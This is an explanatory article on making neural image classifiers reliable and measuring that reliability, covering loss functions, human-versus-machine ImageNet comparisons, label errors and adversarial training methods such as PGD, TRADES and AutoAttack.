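# Training neural networks to be reliable on images, and measuring whether they are

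## What it means for an image system to be reliable

A neural network for images is a program that learns its task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. It takes in a picture and returns an answer, such as the name of the object shown or whether a scan contains a tumour. On some tasks these programs now match or beat people on average accuracy, the share of test images they answer correctly. To be reliable, a system must also keep working on images from a new camera or hospital, on rare cases, and on pictures that somebody has tampered with, and it must give usable warning when an answer may be wrong.

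### How a classifier learns

An image classifier picks one label for each picture from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that researchers use for practice and comparison, has ten labels, including cat, dog and ship. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, according to Batra's university deep learning course, *CS 4803 / 7643*. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. During training, it also receives the correct label.

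The network combines those numbers with a large set of adjustable numbers of its own, called weights, and produces one score per label. Scores can be any size, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here zᵢ is the score for label i, and the sum runs over all the labels. Suppose there are only three labels, and a picture gets scores of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network's answer is "cat", and the top probability, 0.844, is its confidence. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that probabilities are useful because whoever uses the answer can weigh the confidence against the consequences of a mistake. But the probabilities always add up to 1, so even for a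 photograph of a teapot, they are divided among cat, dog and ship.

Training starts from random weights, which give useless answers. Improving them takes a number for how bad each answer is, called the loss. The usual choice for classifiers is the cross-entropy loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the picture above is a cat, the loss is 0.17. If it is a ship, the loss is 3.17. The quantity that training tries to make small is the average over all N training images:

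L(w) = (1/N) Σₙ ℓ(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)

In this expression xₙ is an image, yₙ its label, w the weights, f the network and ℓ the loss on one image. Fleuret, in *Loss and risk*, calls this average the empirical risk, because it estimates the loss to expect on all images of the same kind, of which the training set is a sample. A procedure called gradient descent then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the average, and moves each weight a small step that way:

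w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

The step size is η. In practice each step uses a small batch of images, and training repeats the step many thousands of times.

The error rate is hard to minimise directly because it is not differentiable, according to lecture slides from the University of Illinois. A tiny change in a weight usually flips no answers, so the number of errors stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. The cross-entropy loss changes with every small change in probability, which makes it a workable substitute.

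Because training minimizes the loss averaged over all images, it can favor a change that makes the network fail on a small group of them. Suppose a training set contains 100,000 chest X-rays, of which 99,000 come from a hospital's fixed machines and 1,000 from portable machines used at the bedsides of patients too ill to move. The network answers every image correctly, with a confidence of 0.85 on the fixed-machine images and close to 1 on the bedside ones. A change in the weights then raises the 0.85 to 0.94 but turns every bedside answer into a confident mistake. The loss falls by 0.10 on each fixed-machine image and rises by about 4 on each bedside image, so the total loss falls by about 5,900. The average loss therefore improves, even though the change corrected no wrong answers and made 1,000 correct answers wrong.

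A real network may have enough weights to fit both groups without this trade-off, but a low average does not rule the trade-off out. The average also leaves out X-rays from another hospital, pictures that fit none of the labels, and images altered to cause an error. A low average does not even guarantee good answers on new images of the familiar kind, because, as LORIA's *Empirical Risk Minimization (ERM)* notes, minimising training error without further care leads to memorising the examples. Researchers therefore hold back test images, such as the 10,000 in CIFAR-10. Accuracy on those is a better guide than accuracy on the training set, but it is still an average over images of the same kind.

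### A definition and five measurements

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used framework for managing AI risks, which it is now revising. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes its definition of reliability from an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, under which an item is reliable if it can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". This definition is not specific to AI. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it leaves much open, including what "as required" means for a particular system. NIST's definition of robustness is similarly open because it refers to a variety of circumstances but does not specify any.

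*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) sets out five properties of reliability that a laboratory can measure. CSET's account of the work illustrates them with a classifier that detects tumours.

| Part of reliability | For a tumour classifier | How Corso and colleagues scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar images | New scans from the same type of machine as the training scans | Share of correct answers |
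| Accuracy on shifted images | Scans from another hospital or another maker's machine | Accuracy on shifted images divided by accuracy on familiar ones, averaged over three shifts |
| Out-of-distribution detection | A type of tumour absent from the training data, which the system should flag | Chance that a familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than a foreign one (0.5 is guessing) |
| Calibration | Of the scans given less than a 1% chance of a tumour, fewer than 1% contain one | Typical gap between confidence and the rate of correct answers, converted so that 1 is best |
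| Resistance to tampering | Somebody alters a scan to change the answer | Accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy, with each colour value changed by at most 3 steps out of 255 |

The second row concerns distribution shift, a difference between the images a system was trained on and those it is given in use. Such shifts are ordinary. One collection that Corso and colleagues used contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue, with training images from three hospitals and test images from another. A second has satellite photographs, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onward, by which time buildings and land use had changed. A third has photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with different cameras for training and testing. In all three, the correct label is still on the list, and the system should choose it.

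Out-of-distribution detection deals with pictures for which the list has no correct label, like the teapot. The only good response is to decline to label them. The two demands conflict, because a system that accepts unusual-looking cats may also accept things that are not cats. Spratling argues in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* that the border between familiar and shifted images is arbitrary, because every image outside the training set is new to the network to some degree.

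Spratling's own tests show that one system can do well on one part of reliability and badly on another. He trained a small network of a 2016 design on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. It scored 94.46% on the standard test images and 74.59% on copies with noise, blur, simulated weather and similar damage. When an attack program altered each image by an amount people barely notice, the score fell to 0.00%. Spratling then discarded the network's answer whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, which he set to keep 95% of its correct answers on clean images. Answers still remained for about a quarter of the pictures of objects outside the network's list, and for more than a third of the pictures that showed no object, such as scrambled pixels and random blobs.

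Much larger networks, trained to withstand attack, do better on Spratling's benchmark but do not solve the problem. He counts a response as correct when the network gives the right label or declines to label an image it would have mislabelled. The best CIFAR-10 network he examined responded correctly 77% of the time, averaged over the five kinds of test image, compared with 63% for the small network.

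The choice of five measures is a convention. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) use nine, including how evenly a model's accuracy is spread across the labels and whether its answers depend on the object or the background. They leave out out-of-distribution detection because the result depends on the detection method attached to the network. They also warn that each test is only a proxy for the quality it is meant to measure, which applies equally to the five in the table.

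### Two classifiers that are right 99% of the time

The same 100,000 X-rays can also be a test set for classifiers that decide whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. Classifiers A and B each make 1,000 errors, so both have an accuracy of 99%.

Classifier A's errors are spread across all kinds of patients and machines, and they all occur on images where its confidence is lower. On 95,000 images its confidence is practically 1, and it is right every time. On the remaining 5,000 its confidence is 0.8, and it is right on 4,000 of them. Classifier B has a confidence of 0.99 on every image. It is right about all 99,000 images from the fixed machines and wrong about all 1,000 from the bedside machines.

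Suppose the hospital sends every image with a confidence below 0.9 to a radiologist. With A, the radiologist reads 5,000 images, including all 1,000 that A got wrong, and the other 95,000 answers are correct. With B, the radiologist reads no images and catches none of the 1,000 mistakes. B's confidence is the same on every image, so changing the threshold can only send the radiologist all 100,000 images or none.

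Calibration over the whole test set would not reveal the difference between A and B. B's average confidence and accuracy are both 99%, so on average it is perfectly calibrated. The training loss partly distinguishes them, because cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. B's average loss is 0.056, and A's is 0.025. But B's loss would still be 0.056 if it made its 1,000 mistakes with the same confidence on randomly chosen X-rays, because the loss does not depend on which patients the mistakes affect.

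Those patients are too ill to leave their beds, and a hospital that relied on B would misread all of their X-rays. B's accuracy is also fragile under distribution shift. If bedside images rose from 1% to 10% of the total, its accuracy would fall from 99% to 90%. A would stay at 99%, provided its errors are spread evenly.

Once the hospital knows that B fails on bedside images, it can send all of them to a radiologist, who then reads 1,000 images instead of the 5,000 that A requires, and no error gets through. A known fault in one group can therefore take less work to manage than slight doubt spread across many images. B is dangerous because people who see only its headline figure have no reason to look for the fault. NIST says that accuracy reports may break results down by segments of the data, which could reveal such a fault, and adds that some types of failure do more harm than others.

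For that last reason, medicine has long split accuracy into sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it clears. If 1,000 people in a screening programme of 100,000 have cancer, a program that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate, with a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

### How reliable is enough, and the ten cases

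None of these measurements has a pass mark. Corso and colleagues chose not to set any because tolerable failure rates differ too much between uses. Aviation can require fewer than one failure in a billion hours, while some medical settings accept far more because the alternative is risky too. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, asks how many nines an AI vision system would need to show before anyone trusted it to inspect an oil pipeline for damage. The "given time interval" in NIST's definition is even harder to apply in a laboratory, because a set of test images does not represent any particular length of use. Converting a test score into failures per hour or per mile requires knowing what the system will encounter and how often.

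The next ten cases cover all five measured parts and include tasks whose answer is not a label. In each, researchers or a company published a method or system along with figures on how well it worked. The first is ImageNet, the photograph collection used in many comparisons between machines and people. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing deal with tampering; pretraining and data augmentation deal with new kinds of images; temperature scaling and deep ensembles deal with confidence. Bird photographs and chest X-rays provide real versions of classifier B. A radiology examination gives credit for declining to answer, and in MRI reconstruction the network produces the image that the doctor will read. The last two cases, breast screening in Sweden and driverless cars, take place outside the laboratory, where an error can kill someone and failures are counted over months and miles.

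## ImageNet: do machines recognise objects better than people?

Researchers have reported machines beating people on several image tasks, but each result depends on who took the test and what counted as a correct answer. In 2011 the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum held a competition to recognise German traffic signs, using more than 50,000 photographs of 43 kinds of sign in varied light and weather. Traffic signs are a hard test for a machine because they are designed to be easy for people to read, as Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues point out in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). People scored 98.84%. A committee of 25 networks, which combined their answers, scored 99.46%, and a later network has reached 99.71%. According to *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), the committee made 68 errors on 12,569 test images, half as many as people made. Its developers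 first cropped each sign out of its photograph, so the result does not cover finding a sign on the road. *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks* (2015) breaks the results down by type of sign. People did worse than the committee on speed limits, but they made no mistakes on signs with a unique design, such as the stop sign, while the committee misread 0.8% of those.

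In a study published in 2018, NIST researchers and university colleagues compared people and programs at face matching. They had both rate how likely each of 20 difficult pairs of photographs was to show the same person. The participants included 57 forensic examiners, who compare faces professionally. Guessing would score 0.5 on average, and rating every matching pair above every non-matching pair would score 1. The median examiner scored 0.93, the median student 0.68, and the newest of four networks 0.96. Averaging that network's ratings with one examiner's was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings. NIST now runs continuing evaluations of face-matching programs on far larger collections of photographs. It sets a limit on how often a program may wrongly match two different people, then reports how often the program fails to match two photographs of the same person. No people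 take part, so these evaluations do not update the comparison with examiners.

### One practised annotator against GoogLeNet

The claim that machines recognise objects in ImageNet better than people goes back to a test of two people. ImageNet supplied the photographs for an annual competition that began in 2010, in which programs had to name the object in a picture from a list of 1,000 labels. The organisers took the pictures from Flickr and other search engines and gave each one a single correct label. A picture of a desk may also show a lamp, a keyboard and a mug, with nothing to indicate which object the label names. The competition therefore allowed five answers per picture. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which none of the five is the official label.

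Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, compared people with GoogLeNet, the network that won in 2014. Annotators used a web page that showed a test image beside the full list of labels, with 13 example pictures for each label, and selected five labels. The first annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute. This annotator's top-5 error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The second annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%, against GoogLeNet's 5.8%. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from not realising that the correct label was on the list.

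Russakovsky and colleagues then went through the errors on the larger sample and sorted them by cause. The main causes were these:

| Cause of the error | GoogLeNet (102 errors) | First annotator (76 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Several listed objects in the picture | 24 | 12 |
| Object very small or thin | 22 | 0 |
| Photo filter that distorts colour or contrast | 13 | 0 |
| Painting, toy, shadow or other abstract form | 6 | 0 |
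| Similar breeds or species | 7 | 28 |
| Correct label overlooked | – | 18 |
| Too few example pictures of the label | – | 4 |

The list of labels includes more than 120 kinds of dog, and most people cannot tell that many apart. Much of the human error therefore came from not knowing the dogs or the list well enough, which practice or an expert could improve. GoogLeNet's errors more often involved pictures that the annotator found easy, such as a person wearing sunglasses or an ant on a stem. On 204 images that a second person also labelled, at least one of the two annotators was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet's error was 4.9%.

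Other researchers treated 5.1% as the human level. In early 2015 a team at Microsoft reported a top-5 error of 4.94% and claimed in its paper's title to have surpassed human-level performance. The result was 0.16 percentage points better than one person's, but with a sample of 1,500 images, chance alone could move that person's figure by about one point in either direction, so the two results were indistinguishable. Later networks were clearly below 5.1%, and by 2018 the best were at about 4%. They had beaten one annotator's score on one collection of photographs, a much narrower achievement than the word "superhuman" suggests.

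### New photographs, and five trained people

A network that recognises objects well should score about as well on new photographs of the same kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating the process used to create the ImageNet test images. They collected new pictures from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and hired online workers to check them using the original instructions. The resulting test set of 10,000 images is called ImageNetV2.

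Every model did worse on the new images. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only a network's first answer, fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network on the original images dropped from 83% to 72%, and its top-5 accuracy dropped from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress on that measure.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations. Chance was too weak, since a sample of 10,000 images fixes accuracy to within about one point. Overuse of the old test was more plausible, because researchers had spent years adjusting their networks to score well on the same images. But in that case the later networks, which had gone through the most adjustment, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less. Across all the models, the two accuracies followed a straight line:

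new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

A network that improved from 75% to 80% on the original images would improve from about 63% to 68.6% on the new ones. The progress was therefore real, and the remaining explanation for the lower scores was a difference between the two sets of photographs. Recht and colleagues recovered almost exactly the original scores by using only the easiest of their candidate images. Later researchers traced the gap to a statistical bias in how the replication selected its pictures. Either way, a difference in selection that Recht and colleagues had tried hard to avoid was enough to lower every network's accuracy by a tenth or more.

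The drop would matter less if the new pictures were harder for people too, so Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested people on both sets. In a year-long experiment, five trained people first relabelled 40,000 images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2, recording every label that applied to each picture so that a person or a network could get credit for any correct answer. The researchers then measured how accurately the five could classify images using all 1,000 labels.

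The five people were as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, while every model's accuracy fell. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five over all 1,000 labels. On the 590 labels for objects, excluding animals and other living things, people were still ahead of the best model by 4% on ImageNet and by 10% on ImageNetV2 (11% in another version of Shankar and colleagues' paper). The models' overall parity therefore seems to have depended on the living things, including the dog breeds that the annotators of 2014 had found difficult.

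This comparison is much better than the one behind the 5.1% because it has more people, better labels and a second set of images, and it uses the first answer instead of five guesses. Five people is still a small group, though, and they had trained for the task. Untrained people would do far worse. The comparison also predates several generations of networks, and its conclusion was limited: direct comparisons of accuracy may overstate how well machines do.

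### Wrong and missing labels

Shankar and colleagues had good reason to relabel the images first. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes three faults in the original labels. Many pictures contain several prominent objects but have only one label. Others have the wrong label because the workers who checked them saw only one proposed label at a time. For example, workers agreed that a picture showed a quill, but would have chosen "feather boa" if they had seen that label too. Some labels also duplicate each other, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook".

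To correct these faults, Beyer and colleagues had a set of networks propose labels for the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers usually use for testing. Where all the networks agreed with the original label, the team kept it. For the remaining 24,889 images, five people judged each proposal. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the team discarded the other 3,163 images, which had no valid label. When a recent network disagreed with the original label and the new labels supported only one of the two, they supported the network's answer more often.

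Bad labels can hurt people's scores more than machines', because a network trained on ImageNet can learn the habits of the people and procedures that produced the labels. For example, pictures of desktop computers usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, and often a desk, all of which have labels of their own. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the correct labels would agree with the official label on 29.9% of these pictures. Two leading networks agreed on 71.1%. They had apparently learned which object the labellers tended to name. A person who has seen 13 examples of each label has little chance to learn this. Beyer and colleagues concluded that a significant part of the recent progress on ImageNet came from exploiting such habits.

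In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a network's probabilities to find 5,440 validation images whose labels looked doubtful, and showed each one to five online workers. For 2,916 of them, or 5.83% of the validation set, fewer than three workers confirmed the original label. A majority agreed on a different label for 1,428 of these, and saw both the original object and another for 597. Nobody checked the images that the network had not flagged, so the true number may be higher. On the mislabelled images, large networks agreed with the original labels more often than small ones did, and with the corrected labels less often. However, correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the networks on the whole validation set.

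Estimates of the error rate vary because researchers count different things. Russakovsky and colleagues, who checked only images that the annotator or GoogLeNet had got wrong, noticed about 5 bad labels among 1,500 images, or 0.3%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, cite an estimate that around 20% of the labels have some problem, such as a missing second label or an ambiguous name. Even the 5.83% is larger than the gap of 1.7 points between the first annotator and GoogLeNet. That gap is in top-5 error, which many bad labels don't affect because one of the five answers can still match the label. But the last few points of top-1 accuracy cannot distinguish networks that recognise objects well from networks that reproduce the labels well, including the wrong ones.

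In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every remaining mistake of a few top models on a part of ImageNet where pictures can have several correct labels. These models were already right on more than 97% of the images. Nearly half of their supposed mistakes turned out to be acceptable answers, which raised their scores, but another 40% were obviously wrong to the human reviewers. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 of the worst cases into a separate test, on which a good model should be nearly perfect. The models of 2022 were far from it.

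The most recent relabelling shows how much the choice of labels can favour one kind of machine over another. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (March 2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues published new labels for the 31,250 validation images in 625 of the 1,000 classes. They left out most wild animals, which only experts can label well. About 38% of the images needed more than one label, and 4.3% showed nothing on the list of classes. They then rescored 13 models, including vision-language models, which learn from images and text and can answer questions about a picture.

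| Model | Accuracy with original labels | Accuracy with new labels |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (vision-language model) | 37.1% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o (vision-language model) | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| EVA-02 (network fine-tuned on ImageNet) | 90.1% | 90.0% |

The five vision-language models gained between 6.0 and 10.8 points, while EVA-02, the best model on the original labels, lost 0.1. The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. On single-label images where the new label contradicts the old one, every vision-language model except PaliGemma 2 beat EVA-02, which fits the idea that networks trained on ImageNet learn its labelling habits. Part of the gain, at most 4.3 points, comes from Kisel and colleagues counting every answer as correct when a picture shows nothing on the list. The annotators also saw models' predictions while they worked, which may have biased them towards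 those answers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may score differently.

### Distortions that neither people nor networks had practised

All of these tests use ordinary photographs. For many years, people's clearest advantage was on damaged ones. Researchers measured it with sets such as ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise, artificial weather and similar damage to ImageNet pictures. But networks now train on huge collections of images from the web, where blurred and noisy pictures are common, so a good score on ImageNet-C may only show that a network has met such damage before. (Why broad training data helps is a question for the case on pretraining.)

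For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions that hardly occur on the web. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of small pictures of matching colour. The other five shift strips of the image sideways, redraw it as bent vertical lines, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with stickers cut from other images, or brighten and darken it in a chequerboard pattern. Each distortion has five strengths, from one that is nearly harmless to one that makes the image nearly unrecognisable. To make the task manageable for people, they merged 285 ImageNet labels into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and chair. They also removed pictures that fitted more than one of these, which avoids much of the trouble with labels.

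Nineteen students took the test in a dark laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, had another 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Li and colleagues compared the students' 11,400 answers with the results of 58 vision models. On mosaics, shifted strips and vertical lines, the best models and the best people performed about equally, though people were ahead on the strongest version of the vertical lines. On stickers, geometric shapes and chequerboards, the best model was far ahead of the best person. Only a few years earlier, people had been far better than any network at this kind of task.

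The finding weakens the case for human superiority more than any top-5 score does, because the distortions were new to both the people and the models. It still has limits. For each distortion, Li and colleagues compared the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people, so no single model had to beat people on all of them, and the larger number of models gave more chances of a high score. People had 2.5 seconds per picture, whereas Russakovsky's annotators could take several minutes over a difficult one. The networks may also have used clues that people ignore. Li and colleagues think some models probably identified objects partly from background pixels, which helps when the test shows boats on water but could cause mistakes when a boat is on a trailer.

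A network that matches people may still do badly. One large network in the study was right on 99.8% of the undistorted pictures but on only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the pictures with stickers, averaged over the five strengths. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned it on other images with the same six distortions, and its accuracy rose to 80.6% on the mosaics and 67.4% on the pictures with stickers. The distorted pictures had therefore contained enough information for many more correct answers, but the network had failed to use it because it had not been trained on that kind of damage.

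### Whether machines and people fail on the same pictures

To measure how far the errors of a person and a machine overlap, researchers use error consistency, written κ, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance predicts.

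In 2014, for example, GoogLeNet and the first annotator were both right on 1,352 of the 1,500 images and both wrong on 30, so c_obs is 0.921. Their separate accuracies, 93.2% and 94.9%, give a c_exp of 0.932 × 0.949 + 0.068 × 0.051, or 0.888. That makes κ about 0.30. By chance they would have shared about 5 errors, so some images were evidently hard for both, though a few of the 30 may have had wrong labels.

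On LAION-C, κ between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, depending on the model. Earlier work had found the same range for older networks on other images. The newer models had caught up with people in accuracy, but their errors were no more similar to people's than the older networks' errors had been.

A low κ is hard to interpret without knowing how much people agree with one another. To measure that agreement, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed an existing set of human answers to distorted pictures in 16 categories. They sorted 65 combinations of distortion and strength by how much each one reduced people's accuracy, so that they could compare models on pictures that people found similarly difficult. They excluded the most extreme distortions, on which people were only guessing. Besides error consistency, they measured how often two observers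 who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer.

People's errors agreed with other people's more closely than with those of almost any model. The models that came closest were trained on pictures together with text. How the others ranked depended on the distortion. Convolutional networks are an older design that builds up an image from small local patterns, while vision transformers are a newer design that relates all parts of the image to one another. On mildly distorted pictures, convolutional networks failed more like people than vision transformers did. On strongly distorted pictures, vision transformers failed more like people, and for some distortions the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. Most of the models Xu and colleagues tested are several years old, so the results don't show how the newest vision-language models would compare.

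This mismatch is a problem for a person supervising such a system, because the pictures that look difficult are a poor guide to where the system will fail. But it can be useful when a person and a machine both judge every image, as in the face-matching test or when a radiologist and a program read the same mammogram. In the 2014 sample, the annotator was wrong on 5.1% of the images and GoogLeNet on 6.8%, but both were wrong on only 2%. To benefit from this, somebody still has to work out which to believe when they disagree.

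## Adversarial training: resisting changes made to cause errors

The distortions in LAION-C were easy to see and the same for every network. An attacker can cause more errors with far smaller changes by working out what one particular network is most sensitive to. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong.

An attacker who could change a picture without limit could replace it entirely, so researchers limit how much may change. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, which means the attacker may change all 3,072 colour values in an image at once, each by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. According to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), researchers choose such limits so that the correct label should stay the same. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly whatever the attacker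 does within the limit. The usual tests assume that the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights.

A rough calculation shows how such small changes can flip an answer. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network gives a picture a score of 3 for cat and 1 for dog, and moving any one colour value across its full range would shift the gap between the two scores by only 0.03. Moving that value by 8 steps shifts the gap by less than 0.001. But if the attacker moves all 3,072 values in the harmful direction, and the effects add up, the gap shifts by 2.9 and the answer becomes "dog". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the gap by about 0.05.

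To find the harmful direction, the attacker turns gradient descent around: the weights stay fixed, and the image changes to raise the loss.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training builds this attack into the training itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the average loss with an average of worst cases:

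min over w of (1/N) Σₙ max over δ in S of ℓ(f(xₙ + δ; w), yₙ)

Here δ is a change to the image and S is the set of changes within the limit. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change in S that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding weights for which even that loss is low.

A training step starts with an ordinary batch of images. The program makes a small random change to each one, then calculates for every colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and moves the value 2 steps that way. If a value ends up more than 8 steps from the original, the program moves it back to the limit. In symbols, with x′ as the altered image:

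x′ ← Π(x′ + α sign(∂ℓ/∂x′))

The step size is α, and Π stands for moving values back within the limit. A colour value of 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random change puts it at 103 and raising it keeps increasing the loss, it goes to 105, then 107, then stops at 108. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues repeated the step seven times. The procedure is projected gradient ascent, though researchers usually call it PGD, for projected gradient descent on the negative loss.

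The program then calculates the loss on the altered images, with their original labels, and updates the weights with an ordinary step of gradient descent. When the same image comes up again, the weights have changed, so the program has to search for a new worst case.

It is not obvious that this works, because the worst change depends on the weights, which the update then alters. By Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, a small update of this kind lowers the worst-case loss under certain conditions. Those conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and seven steps find only an approximate worst case, so the evidence that the method works is experimental. During training, the loss on altered images fell steadily. Mądry and colleagues also ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the losses it reached were all similar. Much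 worse changes may still exist, but a search that uses gradients seems unlikely to find them.

Training against a weaker attack is not a good substitute. When Mądry's team trained networks against a single large step instead of seven small ones, the networks learned to cope with the narrow range of changes this produced but had no resistance to the longer search. Network size also mattered, because small networks trained against the strong attack gave every picture the same label.

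With ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 95.2%. Adversarial training reduced this to 87.3%, but the network was still right on 45.8% of the images under a 20-step attack. Spratling's ordinary network scored zero under attack. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 64.2% when the attacker had no access to it and altered the images using a separately trained copy. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant but far from satisfactory.

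### TRADES: a dial between clean and robust accuracy

A network can fail under attack because it was already wrong about the unaltered picture or because the attacker changed a correct answer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as a sum:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The network above had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5%, which add up to a robust error of 54.2%. The name "boundary error" comes from the idea that the pictures it counts lie close to the boundary where the network's answer changes.

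Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own part of the loss:

ℓ(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of ℓ(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first part is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The second measures how far the attacker can move the network's answer away from the answer it gave to the unaltered picture, whether or not that answer was right. Because the second part does not use the label, it can also learn from pictures that nobody has labelled. The number β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much the second part counts. They trained a fairly small CIFAR-10 network with different values:

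| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Increasing it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6 points.

Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which such a trade-off is unavoidable. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between narrow bands, each as wide as the largest change the attacker can make. A classifier that makes no errors on unaltered inputs has a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can push any input into the next band. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, with or without the attacker.

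The example assumes that an alteration within the attacker's limit can change an image's correct label. Researchers intended the limit of 8/255 to be too small to do this to any photograph. If it is, a classifier could in principle label every photograph correctly, altered or not, and the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 would be a fault of current training methods rather than unavoidable. Researchers have argued for both views.

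### Why early defences looked sound and then failed

Papers on many other defences once reported good robust accuracy. Testing every allowed change to an image is impossible in practice, so researchers run an attack and count the images on which it fails. The result is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on some of those images. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look more robust than it is. Randomised smoothing, the next case, gives a proven lower limit.

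Some defences weakened the attack without removing the adversarial examples. An attack that follows the gradient fails if the gradient is zero or misleading, and a network can have such gradients for reasons unrelated to reliability. Suppose a network multiplies all its scores by 100, so that 3, 1 and 0 become 300, 100 and 0. Its answers stay the same, but the probability of "cat" is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero, which gives the attack no direction to follow. Rounding the colour values before they enter the network has a similar effect, and random steps inside the network make the gradient unreliable. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

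Seven defences presented at one 2018 conference relied on masking, according to Zhang and colleagues. For the five they list with CIFAR-10 results, attacks designed to get around the masking reduced accuracy to between 0% and 15%.

Careful researchers could make this mistake because each new defence needed an attack adjusted to suit it, and the people who proposed the defence often chose the attack themselves. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify three common weaknesses in these tests: a fixed step size, the cross-entropy loss, and too little variety among the attacks. To address them, they propose AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to adjust.

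Two of the four are improved versions of projected gradient ascent. They start with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and then continue from the best point so far. One uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a ratio based on the three highest scores, which in its basic form is:

(highest − second) / (highest − third)

For scores of 3, 1 and 0 this is 2/3, and it stays 2/3 if the network multiplies them all by 100, so large scores no longer stop the attack from finding how to change the image. The third attack looks for the smallest change that produces a different answer. The fourth tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if all four attacks fail on it.

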